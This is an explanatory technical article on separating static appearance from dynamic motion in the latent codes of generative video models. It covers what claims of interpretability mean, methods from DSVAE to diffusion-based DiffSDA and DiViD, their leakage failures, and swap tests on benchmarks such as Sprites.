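# Disentangled Latent Factors in Generative Video Models, and How to Tell Whether People Can Interpret Them

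## What is claimed when a video model's latent factors are called interpretable

A generative video model is a neural network that learns from a collection of clips to produce new clips of the same kind. Many of these models first produce a short list of numbers, then turn that list into frames. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built models in which the list has two parts, one for what stays the same throughout a clip, such as a person's face and clothes, and one for what changes from frame to frame, such as pose and expression. A user can then replace either the person or the movement while keeping the other.

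Papers about these models often say that separating the factors makes the model interpretable. *DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) lists interpretability first among the advantages of this separation, and *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a similar list. Both make the claim in their introductions and cite earlier work for it. The claim can mean several different things, which call for different evidence.

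### The Sprites clips

A small set of cartoon clips, now a standard benchmark, makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Li and Mandt (2018), in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, made the clips from the artwork of an open-source video game project. Each clip has 8 frames of 64 × 64 pixels and shows one character performing one action. Characters have four attributes (skin colour, top, trousers and hairstyle) with six variants each, which makes 1,296 characters. The nine actions are walking, casting a spell and slashing, each from three viewing angles. Li and Mandt used 1,000 characters for training and validation and the other 296 for testing. They trained the generative model without the attribute and action labels, which they used only to train a separate classifier that checked the model's output.

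One clip consists of 98,304 numbers, with three colour values per pixel, but five choices are enough to specify it, namely the four attributes and the action. These are the factors of variation of the data. A factor of variation is any property that differs between clips or frames. Skin colour is a static factor because it differs between clips but stays constant within each one. The position of the character's arm is a dynamic factor because it changes from frame to frame. Each clip has a single action label, but researchers count the action as dynamic because it shows only in how the frames change.

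### Codes, encoders, decoders and priors

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to generate data but that does not appear in the data. A model of the Sprites clips might have thirty latent variables, each a number. Their values for one clip or frame are its code. A decoder is a network that turns a code into frames. An encoder takes a clip and outputs a probability distribution over the codes that could have produced it. To generate a new clip, the model draws a code from a distribution called the prior and decodes it. The prior is often a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code.

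Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, put these pieces together as the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains the encoder and the decoder jointly. For a clip $x$ and a code $z$, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's distribution over clips and $p(z)$ the prior.

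The first part is the reconstruction term. The encoder maps the clip to a distribution over codes, the decoder decodes a sample from it, and the term measures how probable the original clip is under the decoder's output. This rewards the encoder for putting into the code whatever the decoder needs to redraw the clip, such as the hairstyle and the angle of the sword.

The second part is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) term, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. Here it penalises information in the code. If the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian for some entry of the code whatever the clip, that entry adds no penalty and carries no information about the clip. If it outputs a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8 units of log-probability, and the entry is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by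 at least that much. The KL term also keeps codes in the region that the prior covers, so a code drawn from the prior has a good chance of decoding into a plausible clip. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the clip, so maximising it improves the model of the data.

Neither term mentions hair or sword-fighting. The objective favours cheap codes that redraw clips well, and a cheap code could spread the hairstyle over all thirty numbers. Any separation has to come from somewhere else, and Li and Mandt took it from the structure of the model. They split the latent variables into a static code $f$, which the model draws once per clip, and a dynamic code $z_t$ for each frame $t$, which it draws given the dynamic codes of earlier frames. The decoder then produces frame $t$ from $f$ and $z_t$ alone:

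$$p(x_{1:T}, z_{1:T}, f) = p(f)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t|z_{<t})\,p(x_t|z_t,f)$$

Since $f$ enters every frame identically, it cannot produce movement by itself. The structure does not as firmly keep static information out of the dynamic code, because every $z_t$ could hold its own copy of the skin colour. This would be leakage, where information about a static factor ends up in the dynamic code, or the reverse.

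A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random draws from a prior into samples, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the idealised contest reaches its optimum when the generator's samples follow the same distribution as the data. For video, *MoCoGAN* (Tulyakov, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the generator one random vector per frame. Each vector has a content part that stays fixed through the clip and a motion part that follows a random process.

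Diffusion models generate by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The starting noise can serve as a code, but Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) found in *Diffusion Autoencoders* that blending the noise codes of two face photos gave pictures resembling neither person. They added an encoder that summarises the image in 512 numbers and fed these to the denoising network. The summary determines the person's overall appearance, while details of hair and skin come from the noise. Zisling and colleagues extend the design to sequences, with one static code per clip and one dynamic code per frame.

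### What "disentangled" means, and to whom

A code divided in this way is usually called disentangled. In the sense most useful here, a code is disentangled if each part of it responds to only one factor of variation or one group of factors. Li and Mandt's static code, for example, represents all four Sprites attributes together, and no single entry need correspond to one attribute, such as trousers. Barami and colleagues set a stricter standard. Given a list of factors and their possible values, they want each factor to have its own set of entries in the code, ideally with no overlap. By this standard, a person's identity should be split further, into age and sex for example.

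Researchers have never agreed on one definition of disentanglement. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, listed open disputes over what the generating factors are, whether a factor may occupy several dimensions of the latent code, and whether the code should have one correct set of axes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reported only a shared intuition that changing one underlying factor should change one factor in the code. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that there is still no universal consensus.

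The candidate definitions disagree about actual cases. Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement through transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. Under their definition, an object's rotations in three dimensions must all share one part of the code instead of having one part per axis, because a quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. Many other methods define factors as statistically independent quantities, which excludes hair length and gender as separate factors because the two are correlated in real footage. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) still counts them as distinct concepts, and proposes that factors are distinct when small changes in each push the image in perpendicular directions.

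Locatello and colleagues describe how the code changes when the world changes, which concerns the encoder. Barami and colleagues instead require each part of the code to control its factor exclusively, which concerns the decoder. Suppose the dynamic code of a Sprites model contains a copy of the skin colour that the decoder ignores. The dynamic code leaks by the encoder's standard but not by the decoder's, since changing it never changes the skin.

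### Three claims inside one word

When someone calls a disentangled code interpretable, they may be asserting any of the following:

- (a) separation: the parts of the code vary independently, so that knowing one part gives no information about the others;
- (b) match: the parts correspond to the factors that really generated the data;
- (c) understanding: a person can name the parts and predict what changing them does.

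Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, similarly treat independence and interpretability as different properties of a code. They point out that unsupervised methods had mostly pursued independence and informativeness, and left interpretability out.

The Sprites outfits give a simple example of separation without match. Suppose the six tops are numbered 0 to 5, and so are the six pairs of trousers. A code could then have two entries, the top's number plus the trousers' number and the top's number plus twice the trousers' number, each reduced to its remainder after division by 6. Each of the 36 outfits gets its own pair of entries, so a decoder can redraw them all without error. If all outfits are equally common, so are all pairs of entries, which makes the two entries independent. But raising the first entry by one while holding the second fixed moves the top two places along its list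 and the trousers one place back, so neither entry stands for a single garment.

Zhu and colleagues give a continuous version of the problem. In pictures of a simple room, one latent variable sets the colour of the wall and another the colour of the floor. Rotating these two axes of the code does not change its statistics, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, but each new axis changes both colours. Higgins and colleagues meet the same problem. In their example, an object moves about a grid and changes colour, and they concede that the transformations might divide into groups that mix colour with position. A code built on that division would satisfy their definition. They call the division unnatural and leave finding the natural one to future work.

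Evidence for separation is comparatively easy to get, because testing whether the parts of the code are statistically dependent takes only the model and its codes, with no labels. The result can depend on which codes are measured. Locatello and colleagues found that the VAE variants they tested mostly made sampled codes uncorrelated, but the encoder's mean outputs, which researchers normally use as the representation, tended to stay correlated. Even full independence would not distinguish a code for tops and trousers from the arithmetic code above.

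Checking for a match requires reference factors to compare the latent factors with. Li and Mandt chose the factors for Sprites themselves, so one can encode two clips that differ only in hairstyle and see which latent entries change. Filmed footage has no such predefined factors, and even a simple scene can be described by several different sets. In an example from Simon and colleagues, the position of a ball on a field can be given by Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and an angle. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, requiring statistical independence favours the Cartesian pair. Simon and colleagues would prefer that pair even without this requirement, because all combinations of its values can occur. Researchers have to choose such a criterion because, as Locatello and colleagues proved, unlabelled data cannot determine the right factors without assumptions about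 the model and the data. A claim of match therefore rests either on known factors or on a theorem and some reason to believe that its assumptions hold for the footage.

A code can match the generating factors exactly and still be one that people can't interpret. Suppose the drawing software behind a set of cartoons built each hairstyle's outline from a mathematical curve, and two coefficients of the curve varied from character to character. A model that recovered each coefficient in its own entry of the code would have found the true factors. But someone changing one entry would see the outline bulge in one place and tighten in another, and would have no word for the change. Colour is a less contrived example. The pixels of a frame are stored as amounts of red, green and blue, so a code with those three entries arguably matches the generating factors. But to predict that adding green turns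 an orange tunic yellow, a person has to know how colours of light combine. The effect of changing an entry for hue is easier to predict. Higgins and colleagues accept either kind of code as a description of colour.

Theorems about whether a code matches the true factors allow some differences that may make the code harder for people to interpret. Simon and colleagues treat a recovered code as correct if it differs from the true factors only in the order of its entries and the scale of each one. An entry for brightness could therefore have almost no effect between 0 and 2, then take the video from dark to light between 2 and 2.1, and still count as correct. Anyone who had seen only the first range would predict the second badly.

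Understanding also depends on how much of the code a person has to deal with at once. "Appearance" and "movement" are good names for Li and Mandt's two parts, and a viewer who knows them can predict that a slashing knight given another clip's static code will turn into a different character, still slashing. But the names don't help the viewer predict the effect of moving the fourth number of the static code by half a unit. A paper that shows people can interpret the whole static code has therefore not shown that they can interpret its individual entries. Viewers can also mislabel an entry. If long hair and female faces mostly occur together in the training clips, a viewer may confidently label an entry "hair length" after seeing a handful of examples, when it changes the face as well.

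Evidence that people understand a part of the latent code has to come from people, by showing them what the part does on some clips, asking them to predict what it will do on others, and counting the correct answers. Researchers often use other evidence instead. Higgins and colleagues noted in 2018 that most work on disentangling relied on comparison with human intuition, which in practice can mean researchers looking over their own model's output. Barami and colleagues use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, both to propose the factors in a dataset and to check whether the right ones changed. If the model labels a change as hair turning from blonde to grey, that is evidence that the change matches a factor the software can label, but it doesn't show whether a person given the latent code could have predicted the change.

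## Building a model that separates appearance from motion

A model that keeps appearance in a static code and motion in a dynamic code can leak in two ways, with appearance entering the dynamic code or motion entering the static code. *Sequential Disentanglement by Extracting Static Information From A Single Sequence Element* (Berman, Naiman and colleagues, 2024) defines these leaks using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another and is zero when the two are independent. Write $f$ for the static code, $z_{1:T}$ for the dynamic codes of a clip with $T$ frames, and $X_s$ and $X_d$ for the clip's true static and dynamic information. A model leaks if $I(z_{1:T}; X_s) > 0$ or $I(f; X_d) > 0$. Under this strict definition, if tall people in the training clips walk more slowly than short people, a dynamic code that records only the walk still leaks, because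 it carries information about height.

Nobody can compute these quantities for unlabelled footage, so model builders choose designs that should make leakage difficult, then use labelled data to measure how much remains.

### The generative structure and the size of the dynamic code

Most later methods start from the model that Li and Mandt proposed in 2018, which has one $f$ shared across the clip and a separate $z_t$ for each frame. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, predicts the distribution of each $z_t$ from the earlier ones. In 2017, MoCoGAN had already used one content vector per clip, which it fed to its generator. But Bai, Wang and Gomes (2021) point out in *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* that GAN-based models of this kind typically learn no encoder. Without one, a user cannot compute the codes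 for an existing clip.

A shared $f$ cannot produce movement by itself, but it can still contain information about the motion. On Sprites, $f$ could encode that the clip shows slashing, which is true of every frame, while $z_t$ encoded only the frame number. The decoder could still reconstruct every clip from $f$ and $z_t$, but replacing $f$ with one from another clip would then change the action along with the character.

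The leak in the other direction is easier to fall into. When the encoder treats the two codes as independent given the clip, the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t|z_t,f)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(f|x_{1:T})\,\|\,p(f)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{1:T}|x_{1:T})\,\|\,p(z_{1:T})\big)$$

The last term barely penalises a model that leaks appearance by copying the skin colour into every $z_t$. The earlier entry, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, had a penalty of about 3.8 units against a standard Gaussian. If the prior drew each $z_t$ independently, eight copies would add about 30. But the prior for $z_t$ depends on the earlier codes, which makes generated motion coherent and also lets a recurrent network learn to predict a constant entry from its previous values. Each later copy then adds a penalty only for the small noise that the prior cannot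 predict. With the best possible prediction, the seven extra copies add $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 8$, or about 1.0, in total. Storing the skin colour in $f$ therefore reduces the penalty by only about one unit per entry, in an objective whose reconstruction term adds up errors over 98,304 pixel values.

Li and Mandt addressed this by making $z_t$ small. If it has just enough entries to describe how one frame changes into the next, it has no room for hair and clothes, so the model has to put them in $f$. This assumes that the pose in one frame takes fewer numbers to describe than the character's appearance, and that the builder can guess how many numbers the pose needs. Berman and colleagues object that the size is hard to tune and that very small codes cannot represent complex motion.

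A model could use one motion code for the whole clip, unrolled by a recurrent network, instead of a code for each frame. Li and Mandt compared the two designs on 5,000 simulated 30-frame clips of a ball bouncing inside an irregular polygon, where a tiny change in the starting position soon leads to a very different path. Their model, with 16 numbers per frame, reconstructed and predicted the ball's path better than two versions with a single motion code of 64 numbers. Errors in a single code accumulate over the clip, while per-frame codes keep them local.

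### What the encoder sees

Li and Mandt tested two encoders. Both compute $f$ from the whole clip. The one they call "factorised q" computes each dynamic code from its own frame:

$$q(f|x_{1:T})\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(z_t|x_t)$$

The "full q" encoder first samples $f$, then computes all the dynamic codes together from $f$ and the whole clip:

$$q(f|x_{1:T})\,q(z_{1:T}|f,x_{1:T})$$

Li and Mandt proposed the second design because content may affect motion. For example, an object's shape can indicate how it will move. This design could also reduce leakage, because an encoder that receives $f$ can in principle leave out whatever $f$ already supplies. The factorised encoder does not receive $f$, and a single frame shows skin colour as plainly as pose. Neither design prevents the motion variables from copying appearance information.

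On Sprites the two encoders gave almost identical results, probably, Li and Mandt suggest, because identity and pose are independent in that dataset. The results differed slightly on recorded speech, where the static factor is the speaker's voice. Li and Mandt tried to verify speakers from each code and reported the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. A code with no information about the speaker would give 50%. Dynamic codes of 16 numbers gave 17.84% with the factorised encoder and 19.20% with the full one, and codes of 64 numbers gave 17.49% and 18.89%. The full encoder therefore left slightly less speaker identity in the dynamic code. Its static code was worse at identifying speakers with 16 numbers (5.64% against 4.78%) and slightly better with 64 (4.82% against 4.94%). The choice of encoder seems to matter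 much less than the large amount of speaker identity that both left in the dynamic code.

### Extra loss terms

Another approach is to penalise leakage during training. Denton and Birodkar (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*, had done this a year before Li and Mandt with DRNET, a network that predicts frames but has no prior over its codes. One encoder, $E_c$, extracts content from a frame and another, $E_p$, extracts pose. The decoder $D$ must redraw a later frame from the earlier frame's content and the later frame's pose, so training minimises

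$$\|D(E_c(x^t),E_p(x^{t+k}))-x^{t+k}\|^2$$

for a random gap $k$. A similarity term pulls the content vectors of nearby frames together, which keeps movement out of them.

An adversarial loss term keeps content out of the pose vector. A small network, the scene discriminator, receives two pose vectors and estimates the probability that they come from the same clip. The pose encoder is trained to keep this estimate at one half. Information about the colour of someone's shirt would help the discriminator match clips, so the pose encoder learns to leave it out. When Denton and Birodkar removed this term on NORB, a set of images of toy objects seen from different angles, the pose vector captured the content and dominated the generated image. This happened even though the pose vector had only 10 numbers against 128 for content, so its small size alone did not keep content out.

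Denton and Birodkar acknowledge that the term assumes pose does not identify a clip. If one clip shows only boxing and another only walking, the discriminator can distinguish them by pose alone, so the term penalises the pose vector for encoding legitimate motion. The term can also be too strong. On clips of two bouncing digits, it removed so much content from the pose vector that the decoder could not match positions to digits until Denton and Birodkar gave the digits different colours. They weighted the term at 0.1 on synthetic clips and 0.0001 on filmed human actions.

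Bai and colleagues worked from the variational objective instead. They describe the extreme case in which each $z_t$ contains all of $f$, so that the decoder no longer needs $f$ at all. Their model, C-DSVAE, keeps Li and Mandt's generative structure and adds three mutual-information terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x_{1:T}|z_{1:T},f)]-\alpha\,(K_f+K_z)+\beta\,\big(I(f;x_{1:T})+I(z_{1:T};x_{1:T})\big)-\gamma\,I(z_{1:T};f)$$

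Here $K_f$ and $K_z$ are the two KL terms from before. The terms with weight $\beta$ reward each code for carrying information about the clip, which helps keep the static code from being empty. The last term penalises information that the two codes share. Bai and colleagues prove that the expression is still a lower bound on the log-probability of the data when all the weights are 1.

Mutual information between a clip and a sequence of codes is hard to compute, so they estimate the two $\beta$ terms by contrast. For each clip they make an altered copy and reward the encoder when the clip's code lies closer to the copy's code than to the codes of other clips in the batch. The choice of alteration determines what each code learns to ignore:

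- For the static code, they shuffle or reverse the frames. The character stays the same, so the static code should not change.
- For the dynamic code, they crop the frames, distort the colours, blur and reshape them. The movement stays the same, so the dynamic code should not change.

Bai and colleagues found that $I(z_{1:T};f)$ fell during training even without a penalty on it, which suggests that the alterations caused most of the decrease.

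These alterations can leave appearance in the dynamic code and motion in the static code. Distorting colours trains the dynamic code to ignore colour, but not the outline of a hairstyle. Shuffled frames of a slashing knight still show slashing, so shuffling doesn't stop the static code from encoding the action. Consistent with this, Berman and colleagues tested C-DSVAE on MUG, a set of filmed faces showing six expressions, and found that a classifier trained on its static codes identified the expression correctly 76.25% of the time. Guessing would be correct 16.66% of the time.

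Comparing a clip with others in the batch also creates a problem. Sprites has nine actions, so any batch of ten clips contains at least two with the same action. The contrastive term still pushes their dynamic codes apart, which the model can achieve by storing static information in them. More generally, Berman and colleagues point out that good positive and negative examples are hard to sample. Zisling and colleagues also count five weights that C-DSVAE users must set to balance its loss terms.

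### Making the latent motion linear

*Multifactor Sequential Disentanglement via Structured Koopman Autoencoders* (Berman, Naiman and Azencot, 2023) builds the separation into the equation of motion. Koopman theory, from the study of dynamical systems, describes nonlinear motion as a linear map acting on suitably chosen quantities. The paper's model, SKD, is trained to encode frames so that one matrix maps each frame's code to the next.

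An encoder first turns each frame into a vector of $k$ numbers, with appearance and motion still together. The model stacks the vectors of all frames except the last of each clip into a matrix $Z_p$, and those of all frames except the first into $Z_f$. It then finds the matrix $C$ that best predicts each frame's vector from the one before:

$$C=\arg\min_{\tilde C}\|Z_p\tilde C-Z_f\|^2=Z_p^{+}Z_f$$

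where $Z_p^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $Z_p$. The model solves for $C$ afresh in every batch of clips, so $C$ is not a set of learned weights. Training adjusts the encoder until a matrix of this kind fits well, using a reconstruction loss and a loss on the predicted frames.

The eigenvectors of $C$ provide the split. If a frame's vector is $\sum_i a_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then $r$ frames later it is approximately

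$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\lambda_i^{r}\,\phi_i$$

A component with eigenvalue 1 keeps its value throughout the clip, while one with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to under 1% of its starting value in seven steps. Appearance therefore belongs in the components with eigenvalue 1, and motion belongs in the others.

An ordinary fit gives arbitrary eigenvalues, so Berman, Naiman and Azencot add a penalty. It pulls a chosen number of the largest eigenvalues, the static ones, towards 1, and penalises any of the rest whose size exceeds a threshold $\epsilon < 1$. How close the static eigenvalues get to 1 depends on the penalty's weight, although Barami and colleagues describe them as fixed at 1.

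The penalty helps keep appearance and motion in separate components, since a component that shrinks at every step cannot hold a constant hair colour and one with eigenvalue 1 cannot hold a moving arm. This separation depends on how well the linear model fits, because the decoder reconstructs the clip from the encoder's own vectors, which need not follow $C$ exactly. The penalty is also less suited to motions that repeat without fading, such as a steady walk. These correspond to complex eigenvalues of magnitude 1, which is above $\epsilon$, so the model has to approximate them with components that decay, though this may do little harm over eight frames.

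Because each eigenvector is a separate component, a user can exchange a single one between two clips, for instance the one for hair colour, after identifying it by eye or with a pre-trained classifier. Barami and colleagues pointed out that eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, so several features can share one. They also saw the same dilemma in the size of $C$ as in the size of $z_t$, since the dynamic components tend to absorb static content when the matrix is large, and a small matrix cannot encode the data. Their successor model, SSM-SKD, computes a separate matrix for each clip and reserves one eigenvector for everything static. That eigenvector differs from clip to clip, so its coordinates can hold skin, hair and clothing, whereas a matrix shared by the batch would leave each clip a single coefficient to describe its whole appearance.

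### Taking the appearance from one frame

If appearance is the same in every frame, one frame should be enough to read it from. Berman and colleagues built their 2024 model, which later papers call DBSE, on this observation. The static encoder sees only the first frame, so the posterior is

$$q(f|x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(z_t|z_{<t},x_{\le t})$$

and the static code cannot contain any movement that happens later.

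The model addresses the other leak, of appearance into the dynamic codes, by subtraction. An image encoder turns each frame separately into a feature vector $g_t$. The model computes the static code $f$ from $g_1$ and passes $g_t-g_1$ for every later frame to the recurrent network that produces the dynamic codes. That network receives random noise in place of the first frame's features. The subtraction cancels whatever the features of all frames have in common before it reaches the dynamic encoder. Li and Mandt mention a similar earlier model, published in 2017 by Villegas and colleagues, that extracted pose from the difference between consecutive frames.

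Training uses the ordinary reconstruction and KL terms, with one weight on the KL terms and another on the reconstruction of the first frame. The method doesn't need mutual-information terms, altered copies of the training data or a limit on code size. Berman and colleagues gave the static and dynamic codes the same length.

They tested the subtraction on MUG by removing it. Replacing a clip's static code with a random one should remove the original person. With subtraction, a classifier still recognised the original person in 2.89% of clips, close to the 1.92% expected by chance. Without it, the classifier recognised them in 39.82% of clips, which means that the dynamic codes had kept much of the person's identity.

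Subtraction removes appearance only if the features are additive, with one part for the person and another for the pose. Pixels are not additive in this way. If an arm in a red sleeve moves to the left, the difference between the two frames is itself partly red. The encoder has to learn features in which the sleeve's colour cancels, and it apparently does so only in part, since a classifier could still identify the person from DBSE's dynamic codes 11.36% of the time. The static code comes from a frame in which the face already has some expression, and a classifier could identify the clip's expression from it 45.06% of the time, which is far above chance but well below the 76.25% for C-DSVAE.

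The choice of frame mattered little as long as it stayed the same. Berman and colleagues tested this on hospital records, using the codes to predict which patients would die. The area under the precision-recall curve, for which higher is better, was 0.473 with the first time step, 0.434 with the middle one and 0.441 with the last. It fell to 0.276 when they drew a new time step at random for every batch. They attribute the drop to the static encoder receiving different moments of the same sequence, which lets dynamic information leak into $f$.

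The method also assumes that the chosen frame shows the static factor. A clip that opens on a person's back or an empty room breaks that assumption. Berman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when some elements of a sequence carry no static information.

### Replacing the decoder with a diffusion model

Zisling and colleagues published DiffSDA at the ICLR conference in 2026. Its encoder resembles Li and Mandt's. One recurrent network reads the whole clip and its final state gives $f$, while another turns the intermediate states into one $z_t$ per frame. The decoder is a denoiser $D_\theta$, which receives a noisy frame along with both codes. Training has a single loss term, which amounts to a weighted squared error between the denoised frame and the clean one:

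$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_\sigma\,\|D_\theta(x_t+\sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ f,\ z_t)-x_t\|^2\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\lambda_\sigma$ a weight that depends on the noise level.

This objective has no KL term, so it does not penalize the model for the information it puts in either code. The separation depends entirely on two design choices. All frames share the static code, which is meant to keep movement out of it, and the dynamic codes are small, which is meant to keep appearance out of them. For one dataset of celebrity interviews, Zisling and colleagues used 512 numbers for $f$ and 12 for each $z_t$. Li and Mandt made the same two design choices in 2018, but their objective also included variational terms.

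To generate new clips, they train a second diffusion model on the codes after the main training. It learns $f$ and $z_{1:T}$ jointly, so the two may depend on each other, whereas the VAE-based models above draw them independently. Sampling the codes jointly lowered a standard measure of distance between generated and real video from 75.03 to 65.23. Choosing this design means giving up statistical independence as a goal, which makes sense for footage in which appearance and movement are related.

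A diffusion decoder can also take information from its starting noise, in addition to the static and motion codes. In diffusion autoencoders, this noise held the details of hair and skin. When Zisling and colleagues combine one person's static code with another's movement, they start from the noise of the clip that supplies the movement, because this improved the results. Some of that clip's appearance could therefore reach the new video without passing through either code.

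*DiViD* (Gheisari and Genovesio, 2025) combines a diffusion decoder with DBSE's use of the first frame and subtraction. The static code comes from the first frame, and a transformer, a network in which every frame's vector can draw on every other's, turns the differences from that frame into the dynamic codes. Both kinds of code have 256 numbers, so the size of the dynamic codes does not stop them from storing appearance. The denoiser uses both kinds through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture weigh the static code against that frame's dynamic code. All frames of a clip receive the same noise during training, which is meant to keep them consistent. *DiViD* also relies on a bottleneck that Gheisari and Genovesio attribute to diffusion itself, in which only essential, unchanging information gets through at high noise levels and frame-specific detail follows as the noise falls.

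The explicit guard against leakage is a penalty added to the usual denoising loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f^{\top}z_t)^2$$

The dot product of the static code $f$ with every dynamic code $z_t$ is zero when $f$ is perpendicular to all of them, but perpendicular codes can still share information. If $h$ is a number for hair colour, then $f=(h,0)$ and $z_t=(0,h)$ have a dot product of zero, yet both contain $h$.

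Gheisari and Genovesio conclude that the penalty keeps static information out of the dynamic code, but the experiment they offer as support does not quite fit this explanation either. They swapped codes between videos of people performing 27 actions and checked the results with a classifier. Without the penalty, the right person appeared in 100% of the clips and the right action in 13.4%. With it, the figures were 98.5% and 31.2%. So identity was already coming entirely from the static code without the penalty. The penalty improved the transfer of motion, and why it did so remains unclear.

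### Two failures and their symptoms

In one common failure, the dynamic code stores everything and the static code ends up empty. Reconstruction error alone won't reveal this, because the decoder still has all the information it needs to produce excellent reconstructions. In Berman and colleagues' results on MUG, C-DSVAE and DBSE reconstructed faces almost equally well, with errors of 224.35 and 223.36, although their static codes differed greatly in how much information about expression they contained.

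If the static code $f$ carries no information, replacing it with a random code leaves the clip unchanged, and swapping in the $f$ of another clip returns the clip that supplied the motion, including the person. Gheisari and Genovesio show an example from SPYL, a 2023 contrastive method, whose "swapped" clip was a copy of the motion source. In a VAE, a KL term near zero for $f$ is an earlier sign that $f$ is uninformative, but DiffSDA has no KL term to monitor.

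The opposite failure loses the motion. The person looks right, but the movement is blurred, reduced or missing, and after a swap the right character does not perform the borrowed action. A dynamic code that is too small causes this, because the decoder cannot redraw a pose that the code cannot represent.

Zisling and colleagues demonstrated both failures by training four versions of DiffSDA on celebrity interviews, with 128 numbers in the static code. They varied the size of the dynamic code and whether all frames shared one static code or each frame had its own. They then swapped dynamic codes between clips, using a face-recognition network to check whether the person had stayed the same and a landmark detector to measure how far the facial keypoints were from those of the clip that supplied the movement.

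| Numbers in each dynamic code | Static code shared by all frames | Same person recognised | Keypoint error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 64.36% | 2.882 |
| 128 | yes | 18.03% | 2.077 |
| 16 | no | 56.75% | 12.64 |
| 128 | no | 48.41% | 12.28 |

Enlarging the dynamic code from 16 to 128 numbers reduced motion error by 28% but lost the person's identity in most clips. With ten frames per clip, the larger setting gives the dynamic codes 1,280 numbers in total, compared with 128 for the static code. Giving each frame its own "static" code ruined motion transfer regardless of size, because the model could then encode movement in the part meant to hold appearance.

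The effect of size depends on the footage. On the simpler MUG faces, increasing the size from 64 to 256 numbers lowered identity preservation only from 95.59% to 92.12%. Using a separate static code for each frame again failed badly, with a classifier recognising the borrowed expression in 16.71% of clips, about chance for six expressions.

A model can lose motion for reasons other than a code that is too small. In Gheisari and Genovesio's tests, which used 256 numbers per frame, DBSE kept the right person in 98.51% of swaps but the right action in only 16.34%. They had rebuilt DBSE with their own encoder and decoder and tuned no method to the dataset, so the result may not show DBSE at its best. Still, a builder whose model loses motion should check the subtraction and the dynamic encoder as well as the code size. Gheisari and Genovesio object that tuning any of these against identity and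 action labels, as many earlier projects did, brings labels into a method presented as unsupervised.

### Devices and assumptions

| Method | Device | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoGAN | One content vector per clip and one motion vector per frame, with no encoder | Content is constant within a clip |
| DRNET, by Denton and Birodkar | Similarity term on content; adversarial term on pose | Pose does not identify the clip |
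| Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder, by Li and Mandt | Shared static code; small dynamic codes | Describing the motion in a frame takes few numbers, and the builder can guess how many |
| C-DSVAE, by Bai and colleagues | Mutual-information terms, estimated with altered copies of clips | The alterations change one kind of factor and leave the other alone |
| SKD, by Berman and colleagues | Linear latent motion, with static eigenvalues pulled towards 1 | One matrix describes the motion of all clips in a batch |
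| SSM-SKD, by Barami and colleagues | One static eigenvector, and a separate matrix for each clip | One constant vector can hold a clip's whole appearance |
| DBSE, by Berman and colleagues | Static code from one frame, whose features the model subtracts from the rest | Every frame shows the static factor, and appearance and pose add up in the features |
| DiffSDA, by Zisling and colleagues | Shared static code and small dynamic codes, with a single denoising loss | Small dynamic codes have no room for appearance |
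| DiViD, by Gheisari and Genovesio | First frame and differences from it, cross-attention and an orthogonality penalty | The first frame shows the appearance, and perpendicular codes hold different information |

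## Testing separation by swapping and resampling codes

If a model separates appearance from movement, decoding one clip's static code with another clip's dynamic code should show the first clip's character performing the second clip's movement. A swap test checks this over many pairs of clips.

### The procedure

Sprites clip A shows a pale character in a green top walking, and clip B shows a darker character in a red top slashing.

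1. The encoder turns clip A into a static code $f^A$ and dynamic codes $z^A_{1:T}$, and clip B into $f^B$ and $z^B_{1:T}$.
2. The decoder makes a new clip from $f^A$ and $z^B_{1:T}$, and usually a second one from $f^B$ and $z^A_{1:T}$.
3. A judge labels each new clip. The judge is usually a classifier that the researchers have trained on real clips with known labels. For Sprites it gives the skin colour, top, trousers, hairstyle and action.
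4. The tester compares each label with the clip it should have come from. In the first new clip, the four attributes should match A and the action should match B.
5. After many pairs, the tester reports how often each label matched.

If the new character has B's dark skin, the dynamic code carried appearance. If the character walks, either the static code carried the action or the decoder did not use the dynamic code. Some labels match by chance. With six equally common skin colours and randomly paired clips, a decoder that returned clip B unchanged would still match A's skin colour about 17% of the time.

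The test applies the decoder's standard of leakage, so a copy of the skin colour that the decoder ignores goes unnoticed.

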